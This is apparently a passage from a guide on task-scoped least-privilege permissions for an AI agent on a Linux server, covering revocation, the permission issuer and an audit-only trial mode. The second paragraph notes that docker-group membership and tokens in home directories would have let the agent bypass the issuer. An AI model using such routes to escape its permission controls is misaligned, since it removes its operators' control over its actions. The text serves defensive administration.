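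Withdrawing a permission is harder on a server than in a system of separate tools. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorizing each call correctly and maintaining least privilege over a permission's whole lifetime. On Linux, a process that has opened a file can normally keep reading it after an administrator removes the permission. When a task ends, the runner should therefore withdraw the permission and make sure that all processes started by the account are stopped.

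The program that grants and withdraws permissions also needs considerable power, and an error in it could affect every account it manages. According to Parkinson and colleagues, the guarantees of elastic least privilege hold only if the agent has no way to act except through the issuer. On web1 in October, the docker group and the tokens in people's home directories would have let the agent bypass it. An administrator should therefore narrow the account's permissions before adding such a system.

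Noyan describes a mode that records the requests the system would have refused but allows them. An administrator considering task-scoped permissions can run this mode as a trial for a month or two and compare the predictions with the permissions each task used. For an account with as few permissions as the new shop-deploy, the trial may show that there is little left to withhold.
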